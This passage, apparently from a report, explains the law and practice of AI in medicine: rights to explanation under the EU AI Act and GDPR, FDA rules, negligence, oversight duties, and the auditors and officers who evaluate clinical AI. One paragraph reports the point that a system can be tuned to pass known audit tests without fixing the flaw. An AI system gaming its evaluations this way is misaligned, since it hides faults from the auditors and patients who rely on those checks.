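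ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making* gives the wording. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of the output of a high-risk system "listed in Annex III". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The radiologist's nodule software is high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, and diagnosis isn't on the Annex III list. Her patient therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86, however serious the diagnosis.

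A patient whom software placed low in an emergency department's queue has a better claim, because emergency triage is on the list. This is presumably true even if the software is also a medical device, since the July regulation recognises that a system can be in both annexes.

It is less clear when the right begins. The European Commission's *Article 86* page lists the right in Chapter IX of the Act, and the postponed duties are in Chapter III, so the right formally applied from 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, and the Act exempts operators of systems already on the market until the design of those systems changes. A patient who invoked Article 86 today would probably fail on one of these grounds.

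Even where the right applies, the deployer only has to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. A hospital might write: "The software suggested category 3. The nurse considered this with your blood pressure and confirmed category 3." This covers both, but the patient still doesn't know why the software suggested category 3. A court might require more, since the explanation must also be meaningful, but the article doesn't expressly require the deployer to disclose the inputs or patterns behind the output.

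#### The data-protection right

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 of the AI Act matters only where this right doesn't already provide an explanation.

The EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed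 if her personal data had been different.

If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides what the customer may see. This right is stronger than the one in Article 86 because it covers how the system used the customer's own data. An authority could also check the company's answer by changing the data and rerunning the system. Without this check, the company could choose a true but unhelpful example, such as how the result would differ if the customer were 20 years older.

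The right to an explanation mainly covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and a clinician usually makes the final decision about a patient. Ankolekar points out that human oversight, meant to protect patients, may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. An earlier judgment by the same court, *SCHUFA* (2023), partly addresses this problem by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A patient could make the same argument about a doctor who always follows the software, but would need records showing this. The argument would be harder to make against a radiologist who examined the scan herself.

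Patients also have rights that apply whether or not AI is used. Doctors in England must explain the material risks of a treatment, the alternatives and any uncertainty in the diagnosis. The radiologist would therefore have to discuss the options for the nodule, but she wouldn't necessarily have to say what the software had relied on.

### Explaining a system to the clinician

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must state its purpose, its expected accuracy and the conditions that may affect that accuracy. They must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a developer could comply by reporting good validation results without explaining individual outputs. This is defensible if the results are detailed enough for a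 doctor to know when to be careful.

American device law goes further in one respect, because some software escapes FDA regulation only if a professional can check its reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
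- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that analyses images fails the first condition, so the nodule software is a device no matter how well its results are explained. The rule is blunt, since a radiologist can look at the same scan, but it stops vendors from avoiding regulation by adding a heat map.

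In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. More software can therefore reach clinicians without FDA review, which makes the fourth condition more important.

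To meet that condition, the guidance recommends describing in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, how the algorithm works, the data it is based on and the results of clinical testing. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to meet the condition, because a clinician may not have time to review this information.

In the statute, the "basis" for a recommendation can mean the medical grounds for it or what made the software produce it. If software recommends a drug and cites a guideline and the patient's kidney function, the doctor can check whether these support the drug, but they may not be why the software recommended it. An LLM could choose the drug because of a misleading sentence in the chart and then cite a suitable guideline. The statute seems to require only the medical grounds, which do help the doctor catch bad advice. Software can also meet this requirement by enabling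 a review, even if no one carries one out.

#### What health-record vendors must disclose

Many American hospitals get predictive tools from the company that supplies their health record system. Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required vendors of certified record systems to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include its purpose, the data used to train it, and how the vendor tested its accuracy and fairness. If the rule had existed in 2018, a hospital could have asked for this information before adopting Epic's first sepsis model.

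The rule makes vendors responsible for the tools they supply, but not for other tools a hospital connects to the record. The information it requires also describes only the model, so a vendor can complete every field without explaining any patient's score. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosures to reduce the burden on vendors. A hospital should check whether that proposal has become final, and could ask for the same information in its contract either way.

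### Overseeing the system

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, deployers must also follow the instructions, monitor the system, manage the input data and report risks.

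An organisation could meet the staffing duty on paper by naming someone. IAPP says companies often point to an organisational chart, and lists what would count as evidence instead: a named reviewer, the decisions they may take, what triggers an intervention, whom to alert, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Even this evidence shows only that someone could intervene, not whether clinicians notice wrong advice. The law doesn't require a hospital to measure how often they notice it.

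All deployers already have a general duty over their staff's AI literacy, but the July regulation weakened it. They must now take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The same regulation made bias audits easier, though it doesn't require deployers to look for bias. It lets them use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so where this is strictly necessary and other data won't do.

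American civil rights law imposes a limited duty to examine decision-support tools. A 2024 rule implementing Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating through these tools. Since May 2025 it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension to gender identity in October 2025 but left the duty concerning tools in place.

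A hospital could meet its duty to search for tools with suspect inputs, list every one, and still miss the care-management algorithm described earlier, which predicted cost and didn't use race as an input. The ban on discrimination would still apply to that algorithm.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent licensed professional must decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of other patients, and state regulators can inspect it. A signed refusal doesn't show whether the physician studied the file or accepted the software's suggestion in seconds, so an inspector would also need to see how long each review took and how often the physician disagreed with it.

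Hospitals can also follow voluntary guidance. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published seven elements of responsible use. They include a governance structure, telling patients about AI where appropriate, local monitoring, bias assessment, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. Ignoring them does not in itself break the law. Agyei proposes duties that cover a system's whole life, and she likewise doesn't claim that the law already imposes each one. Such guidance usually gains force only when accreditors, insurers or courts treat it as the normal standard.

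### Answering for harm

English courts decide whether a doctor was negligent by asking what a reasonable doctor would have done, not by comparing her accuracy with a machine's. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies this test to AI. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that the opinion must have a logical basis.

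Berz argues that doctors don't have a duty to follow a system just because its average results are better. The system may outperform the average doctor but not a particular doctor, and it may do worse for patients like hers. She should have to justify ignoring its advice only if three conditions hold: the system is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE (which issues national guidance for the English health service) has endorsed it, and she can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Evidence that the system performs badly in her patient population could then be a sufficient reason to ignore the advice, but unease about AI alone would not.

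A doctor who follows an endorsed system has probably acted reasonably even if the system was wrong. Berz gives the example of software that misses a brain tumour. The doctor could still be negligent if she used the software outside its intended scope, ignored a published limitation, or didn't investigate when other evidence contradicted it.

Berz accepts heat maps and methods such as SHAP and LIME as ways to meet the third condition, which makes it weaker than it looks. These can misdescribe what produced an output, so a court could find that a doctor had an adequate explanation when the explanation was only plausible. Berz's test of whether the recommendation fits the patient's presentation is more practical, because the doctor can check this herself.

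#### Dividing the fault

Suppose a patient goes home with a broken hip because the fracture detector missed it on a portable X-ray. Different parties could be responsible, depending on the evidence.

| What the evidence shows | Who appears to be at fault |
|---|---|
| The developer knew about the weakness and didn't disclose it | Developer |
| The instructions excluded portable X-rays, but the hospital used the system on them | Hospital |
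| The hospital told staff to read these images themselves, and the doctor didn't | Doctor, with the hospital usually liable as her employer |
| The developer's tests were thin and the hospital did none | Possibly both organisations |

These are likely starting points rather than fixed rules, and the patient must still prove that the mistake caused her injury. If a careful radiologist would also have missed the fracture, her claim may fail. Berz would place more of the burden of justification on the institutions that design, approve and endorse systems, because a doctor at the bedside can't validate them. When several companies have adapted a model, it may be impossible to tell whose change caused the error. Berz suggests that legislators consider dividing liability in such cases according to each party's contribution, or compensating patients without proof of fault.

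The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for patients to bring claims against developers. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses.

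#### When the records are missing

A patient in England normally has to prove negligence on the balance of probabilities, and the hospital or developer holds most of the evidence. Missing records don't reverse that burden, but they can help the patient. In *Keefe*, a 2010 case that Berz discusses, an employer hadn't taken the noise measurements the law required, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence about noise more favourably and the employer's more sceptically.

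In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), a missing call log didn't help the claimant, because there was no duty to keep it. How much a missing record matters can therefore depend on whether there was a duty to preserve it. Berz argues that courts could treat missing AI outputs in the same way, and that hospitals should record both the AI's advice and how clinicians weighed it. A ticked box marked "AI output reviewed" would prove little about how they weighed it.

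The EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply in England, leaves room for dispute over how long hospitals must keep an AI system's logs. Suppose an EU hospital's system misses a tumour in March, the hospital deletes the log in September, and the patient learns of the tumour two years later. The hospital could say that it kept the log for the required six months, but the patient's lawyer could reply that six months is only the minimum and that the period must suit the system's purpose, which for cancer detection means years. In some countries, a breach of the logging duty might itself support a claim. Berz gives the example of Germany, where people can sue over violations of laws meant to protect them, though they must still show that the violation caused the damage.

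A hospital can avoid that dispute by keeping the audit trail, including the doctor's own assessment, for as long as it keeps the patient's medical record. The audit trail might prove that the hospital was at fault, but it might also show that the doctor questioned the output and had good reasons for her decision.

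## Who evaluates AI decisions, and which of these jobs are new?

Someone has to read the audit trail. In 2017, *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, predicted that companies would need entirely new kinds of employees for work like this. James Wilson, Paul Daugherty and Nicola Morini-Bianzino of the consulting firm Accenture based the forecast on a study of more than 1,000 large companies that were using or testing AI. They expected three groups of jobs, all requiring skills that "have no precedents". Trainers would teach AI systems how to behave, explainers would help managers understand the outputs, and sustainers would keep the systems working as intended and deal with any harm.

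The evidence so far suggests that most of the evaluation has gone to auditors, compliance staff, statisticians and clinicians who already had jobs.

### How the forecast turned out

The forecast was most accurate about trainers, although few of the predicted titles seem to have caught on. *Will your kids be ready for these jobs* (Fox, 2018) lists some from a later book by Daugherty and Wilson, such as empathy trainer, personality trainer and data hygienist. Data annotator is now a more common title. The World Economic Forum (2026) counts 1.3 million new AI roles, including annotators, AI engineers and forward-deployed engineers, who set up AI tools at a customer's site. According to Mint, AI companies increasingly recruit specialists in medicine, law and finance to train their models. The chief executive of Mercor, which recruits such specialists, says they earn $90 an hour on average. This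 work can add to a specialist's income without changing her occupation, as when a doctor corrects a model's answers in the evenings.

Explainers are harder to find as a separate occupation. Software produces the heat maps and attributions, and the person who has to explain a decision is usually the one who made it, such as a radiologist or loan officer. One predicted explainer job, the algorithm forensics analyst, would investigate why a system had caused harm. An AI auditor might do that work today.

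Sustainers resemble the people who now govern and monitor AI systems, but their work had precedents. Banks already employed model validators, and large companies had internal auditors. In a comment under the article, a reader pointed out another weakness, that it gave no numbers for the jobs.

### What each person examines and may stop

Employers divide this work differently and use the titles loosely, so the table shows only a typical arrangement.

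| Role | Examines | Produces | May stop | How new is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI auditor | A system, its records and how staff use it | A report against stated criteria | Usually nothing directly | Old occupation, new subject |
| AI governance specialist | Contracts, legal duties and the list of systems in use | An inventory, policies and risk assessments | A purchase or launch that breaks the rules | New title, often added to an existing job |
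| Model validator | One model's design, data and test results | A validation report with limits on use | Approval of the model | Old in banking |
| Chief AI officer | All of an organisation's AI projects | A strategy and decisions on what to buy | Any AI project | New executive post |
| Chief health AI officer | Clinical AI tools and their effects on patients | Approvals and plans for local testing | A clinical tool, often through a committee | New post, often for a clinician |
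| Clinical safety officer | Ways a system could harm patients | A hazard log and a safety case | A launch or continued use, on safety grounds | Established in England, with AI as a new task |
| Supervisor of AI agents | An agent's actions while it works | Corrections and referrals to specialists | A single action, or the agent | Mostly a new task in an old job |
| Decision designer | How software and staff share a decision | Thresholds, screen layouts and rules for referral | Nothing after launch | Mainly a forecast |

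The title "AI auditor" doesn't yet describe one job. Briefly's *Meet your AI auditor*, a summary of a ZDNET article, puts American salaries for the role at $50,000 to $105,500. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Auditor*, a career guide, gives $130,000 to $188,000. The ranges don't overlap, presumably because the first includes people who check outputs for quality and the second covers mostly experienced audit professionals. In the ZDNET article, the software executive Zohar Bronfman says that AI auditors exist only "in a very rudimentary form" and that quality assurance teams are the closest thing to them. According to the career guide, employers still advertise many junior posts under "IT auditor".

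In health care, the auditor may be a consultant the hospital already uses for cybersecurity. Kevin Dunnahoo audits health care organisations for the consulting firm Protiviti. He says in IT Brew's *How to prepare for a healthcare AI audit* that many boards now want a yearly review of AI governance. The boards ask which AI the organisation uses, how staff use it and how the organisation controls it.

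Governance specialists and auditors both ask for documents, so they are easy to confuse. The specialist helps write the rules and run the approvals, so she shouldn't later audit whether they work. An auditor who finds a gap in the inventory of AI systems can report it, but if she also fills it, she will be checking her own work the following year.

Independent model validation was standard in American banking long before companies began using AI on a large scale, though some companies present it as a new occupation. PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn’t Exist Before AI* (2026) reports that the software company Box has created 13 new job categories, including "model evaluator", and that this function didn't exist before large-scale AI use. Some of the work at Box probably is new, because choosing between several LLMs for a business task is different from testing one credit model. Box's chief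 executive told The New York Times that the company is hiring partly because it sells AI, a reason most hospitals don't have.

The chief AI officer is more plausibly a new job. Mint describes a role that requires both technical expertise and industry knowledge, and involves managing as many as 11 generative models in a typical large company. A hospital's chief AI officer also needs to understand clinical evidence. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model, later became chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health. In both companies and hospitals, the job has a conflict of interest, because an executive whose success depends on getting staff to use AI also decides when to stop using it.

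The clinical safety officer is the clearest example of an existing role with a new task. NHS standards in England require both the maker of a health IT system and the organisation that installs it to appoint one, who must be a registered clinician. The standards cover AI as well as ordinary software such as electronic prescribing. An officer used to that software may expect the same input to give the same output every time, which isn't a safe assumption with an LLM.

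People already supervise AI agents outside medicine. Mint quotes Himanshu Palsule, who runs a skills-training company, on the remote worker who helps passengers when a driverless taxi breaks down and locks them in. In a hospital, the supervisor might be a booking clerk who reviews the appointments an agent has made. Approving or rejecting them would not be enough, because an agent can introduce a new error after someone corrects the first.

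The job of decision designer is mainly a forecast, but people already do its tasks. In every hospital that uses the fracture detector, someone chooses the alert threshold and decides whether the doctor sees the output before or after reading the X-ray. A clinician, the IT department or the vendor usually does this as an extra task. Other predicted roles are further off. West (2026), in *Organizations will need AI and robot relations departments*, proposes a department for managing relations with AI. Daugherty and Wilson predicted a "machine relations manager" eight years earlier.

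### One system, from purchase to incident

Suppose the hospital with the fracture detector has all of these people except a decision designer. Before the hospital signs the contract, the governance specialist adds the product to the inventory and asks for the datasheet, access to the logs and advance notice of every update. The validator then runs the detector on past patients and finds that it misses 35% of fractures on portable X-rays.

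The clinical safety officer records the hazard that a patient with a broken hip could go home because the screen shows no fracture. She accepts the system on the condition that staff don't use it on portable X-rays. The chief health AI officer approves it only for the fixed machines. A radiologist and someone from IT do the decision designer's job by setting the software to hide its output on portable images, so that a tired doctor doesn't have to remember the rule.

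In June the developer updates the software. The new version reads the machine's label differently, and the output now also appears on portable images. A doctor on the night shift sees "no fracture" and sends an 84-year-old woman home. An AI agent reads the same result and cancels her follow-up scan. She comes back two days later, unable to stand.

The clinical safety officer switches the detector off that morning. The validator runs the original test cases through the new version, and radiologists reread every portable X-ray taken since the update. The agent's supervisor looks for other scans the agent cancelled for the same reason. The governance specialist finds that the developer had announced the update in an email to a manager who had left.

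The auditor comes last and reviews all these people's work. The audit trail shows the software version, the output on the doctor's screen and the time of the cancellation. From this she can tell that the validator found the weakness and the hospital chose a sensible restriction, but nobody was responsible for checking the restriction after an update. She reports this to the board and recommends that no update go live until the validator has tested it, including the settings that hide the output.

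A small hospital can't employ a separate person for each role. One doctor with protected time might act as validator and safety officer, and the IT manager could keep the inventory. Someone else should do the audit, because a doctor who approved the restriction may be slow to notice that it failed.

### How many of these jobs exist

The most widely quoted figure is a 234% rise in job advertisements for AI risk and governance specialists in the G7 countries between the year to June 2024 and the year to June 2025. It comes from *ICT in Motion* (2025) by the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of ten companies including Cisco, Google and Microsoft. Advertisements for machine-learning engineers rose by 145% over the same period.

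A rise of 234% means about 3.3 times as many advertisements, but it doesn't show how many there were. Growth rates are often large when the starting number is small. Mint reports that start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator had 63 openings for forward-deployed engineers, up from four a year earlier, which is growth of 1,475% but only 59 more openings. The consortium's report also ranks the five most advertised technology jobs in each G7 country, and the governance specialist isn't on any of those lists.

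The figure also depends on the choice of jobs. The member companies, several of which sell AI, chose the 50 roles for their importance to the companies' own AI plans and training programmes. Neither AI auditor nor model validator is among the 50. The figure is reasonable evidence that employers want more people to manage AI risk, but it can't show how many people evaluate individual decisions.

Internal auditors rose from 0.057% of jobs in October 2023 to 0.089% by early 2026, according to data on more than 9,000 companies from the pay-data company Pave, cited in Mediabistro's *The AI boom’s quiet hiring spree*. For a company with 10,000 employees, that would be an increase from about six internal auditors to about nine. Pave attributes the increase to companies needing to be able to reconstruct decisions made with AI.

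That explanation is plausible, but the figures can't confirm it because they include all internal auditors, even those who only check expense claims. The share would also rise if more large companies joined Pave's sample, if companies hired auditors before listing on the stock market, or if they cut other jobs. Pave points out that hiring sped up in late 2025, when many companies moved from trying AI to relying on it. That timing fits the explanation, but other things also changed in 2025. Pave could test the explanation better by counting how many of the job advertisements for new auditors mention AI.

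Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, analysed 1,143 American advertisements for privacy jobs from June to August 2025. AI appeared in 51% of the advertisements but in only 68 job titles, about 6%. Some of those titles, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance", were plainly existing titles with AI added. Yener and colleagues conclude that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy roles.

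The 51% probably overstates how many of these people work on AI. The researchers searched for words and did not measure how accurately the search identified real duties, so it could have counted a job only because the employer described itself as an AI company. They also searched only for privacy jobs, so they would have missed a hospital's ad for an "AI safety lead" with no privacy duties. Yener and colleagues say their data can't show whether a separate AI governance occupation is emerging elsewhere.

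The researchers used software to sort the advertisements into 18 topics by their wording. Health care privacy was the second largest topic, with 18% of advertisements. "AI" was among the ten most distinctive words for data governance, risk monitoring and one kind of legal work, but not for health care privacy. Health care employers may have been slower to write AI into these jobs, or AI may have been too common across all the topics to stand out.

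Numbers for hospitals are scarcer. IT Brew cites a 2026 survey of 120 American health care leaders in which three out of four used or planned to use at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. The national figures on local testing, given earlier, count hospitals that tested a model. Neither source shows how many employees do this work or how much of their week it takes, which would be a better measure of a hospital's capacity than the number of people with AI in their titles.

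### What the certificates test

ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in May 2025. According to the Tech Jacks Solutions guide, the exam has 90 multiple-choice questions, divided about equally between governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit tools and techniques. Candidates must already hold an audit or accounting qualification, but they don't need to have worked in a hospital. A radiologist who has spent years finding faults in imaging software would still need such a qualification before taking the exam.

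The IAPP offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate. Its exam has 100 multiple-choice questions on governance and policy, and anyone may take it. Employers rarely asked for it in the summer of 2025. Yener and colleagues found 16 mentions of it in 1,143 job advertisements, compared with 373 mentions of the IAPP's main privacy certificate.

Both exams can test whether candidates know what drift is and which documents to request, but a multiple-choice question can't test whether they would notice that 14 of 30 missed fractures came from the same machine. A practical exam could test this by giving them a set of records with a hidden fault to find.

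A company can seek a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to show that it has a proper system for managing AI. A related standard published in 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of the bodies that issue these certificates. For a hospital, a vendor's certificate means that a qualified body has examined how the vendor manages AI, including how it assigns responsibilities and handles risks. It does not measure how well the vendor's product performs, such as how many fractures it misses.

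#### California's register

California's will be the first of these schemes to ban unregistered auditors by law. CIO Dive reports that on 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors, along with a companion law on independent organisations that verify AI systems. The register must be in place by 1 January 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering.

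Registered auditors must pay a fee, provide information about themselves and sign a statement in each report that they followed the law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. The summary doesn't mention an exam, so registration will identify auditors but may not show that they are competent.

The law also doesn't require companies to have their systems audited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the law describes the register as preparation in case a later law requires audits. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards audit requirements.

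Legislators weakened the independence rules during drafting. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they take part in the audit. It also bans audits where a financial, business or employment interest could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. An auditor who hopes to work for the company could therefore apply soon after finishing the report, and the state would have to prove that this hope had amounted to such an interest. Licensed accountants and accounting firms can be exempt from some of these rules, although the state accountancy board must investigate complaints about them.

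### What makes an auditor credible

#### Independence from the seller

If the vendor of the fracture detector hires the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the vendor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls this a second-party audit, because the auditor is a contractor working with the developer. It lists the "big four" accounting firms among the companies that offer such audits, and argues that researchers and civil society groups must also be able to audit from outside.

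The worry has a long history in other fields. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites auditors whose judgement suffered because the company they audited had selected, paid or employed them, and companies that used non-disclosure agreements to hide bad findings. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) includes traditional audit firms, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital among the forces shaping AI auditing. A young audit company that must show investors rapid growth can't easily afford to lose a large client over a harsh report.

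A hospital that pays for its own audit avoids the vendor's conflict of interest, but has its own if it has already announced the system to the press. Several hospitals could share the cost of one auditor and agree beforehand to publish the result. This would also spare the vendor from answering the same questions many times, which might make it more willing to provide access.

#### Access to more than the outputs

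Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Example with the fracture detector |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Cover the metal marker and rerun the image |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the activity of the network's neurons | Train a probe to identify the scanner |
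| White-box | The whole model, including its parameters and the ability to retrain it | Calculate which tiny changes to an image would hide a fracture |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Count the training images from portable machines |

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why auditors need more than a system's outputs. An AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so an auditor finds only the failures she thinks to look for. She also can't examine one component separately, for instance to check whether a filter is hiding a fault in the underlying model. And a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system to pass them without fixing the flaw.

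*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum. An auditor can use it on any kind of model, and the results show how the system actually behaves, while documents about it may not. The results show this only if the auditor tests the version the hospital runs, with the same settings. The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, since both imply that an audit based on documents alone is not enough, and the second also discusses when stronger access is necessary.

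Black-box tests on a hospital's own patients, plus the developer's documents, would probably be enough to answer most of the hospital's questions. The portable X-ray problem was found that way. White-box access matters when an auditor has to find out why a system fails or whether a repair has removed the cause. Casper and colleagues write mainly about the most advanced general models, where dangerous abilities may stay hidden in ordinary use. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates such models and would benefit from better access, though that doesn't make their technical points wrong.

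Developers often object that full access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis through an interface that prevents them from copying the model, or having them work in a secure room at the company. They also want every audit to state what access the auditor had. A hospital that reads "we found no evidence of shortcuts" needs to know whether the auditor examined the network or only its outputs.

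#### Clinical knowledge and the power to halt use

Some faults are visible only to someone who knows medicine. A statistician could have confirmed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, but recognizing the danger took clinical knowledge. An audit team for a clinical system therefore needs a clinician from the right specialty to help choose the tests and interpret the results. The team also needs someone who understands the ward's routine, which a visiting specialist may not.

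An auditor who finds a dangerous fault also needs a way to get the system stopped. If she could stop it herself, she would be partly responsible for running a system she is supposed to judge from outside. It seems better to let the clinical safety officer suspend a system at once and to let the auditor report directly to the board, which must answer in writing by a deadline. If the board keeps the system running, it then has to put its reasons on record.

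#### What auditors say

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people who audit algorithms or do closely related work, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They concluded that without clear standards, claims that a system has been audited are hard to verify. Their recommendations include compulsory independent audits against defined standards, publication of the main findings, a system for reporting harm, and a role for the people most likely to be harmed. They also suggest formally evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them.

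Compulsory audits would bring auditors work. Auditors have less to gain from publishing their findings or being evaluated themselves, so their support for those recommendations is more persuasive. California has taken up a small part of the recommendation to evaluate auditors. The survey predates the spread of LLMs and agents, which have made it harder to define what an auditor should test.

### How far AI is taking over audit work

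AI can already do parts of the auditor's job. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built AI agents to help people audit a shopping assistant. One agent suggests questions that might make the assistant give a harmful or misleading answer. Another flags possible failures in the answers, a third drafts the report, and a fourth combines many reports for the company's staff. The auditor still chooses what to test, decides what counts as a failure and submits the report.

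Park and colleagues had 71 people audit a shopping assistant with and without this help. With it, the average share of attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of approaches. That is a large improvement, at least for a shopping assistant, where most people can recognise bad advice.

The auditors' own judgement seems to have suffered. They often accepted the AI's assessment of a failure and its draft report with few changes, so their final say on what counted as a failure was partly a formality. The AI's suggestions also sometimes narrowed what they tried next. The auditors were showing the same automation bias that they are supposed to catch in others. This could matter more in a clinical audit, because LLM judges and clinicians often disagree about which decisions are unsafe.

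Four specialists in responsible AI who reviewed the results wanted to know what the audits had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a repair. They also thought someone must maintain and evaluate the auditing agents. Automation therefore creates some audit work as well as removing some.

Automated monitoring also has gaps. Dunnahoo told IT Brew that the biggest problem now is "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval. Some products detect these tools by monitoring the hospital's network, but they may miss AI-enabled glasses that a doctor connects to the internet through her own phone. An auditor would have to learn about those by talking to staff.

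The Tech Jacks Solutions guide rates the risk of AI displacing auditors as low. That may hold for senior auditors, who set the scope of an audit and argue with the vendor, but drafting reports and categorising outputs are natural tasks for beginners. If software takes over those tasks, employers may hire fewer juniors, and it is unclear where future auditors would learn to recognise failures on their own.

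A hospital could test its auditors the same way as its clinicians, by planting known faults in a copy of its records. Suppose auditors find 12 of 20 faults alone and 16 with the software. The software helps overall, but the hospital should also check whether the 16 include all of the 12 they found alone. Any that are missing are faults the auditors could find themselves but stopped looking for once they had the software.
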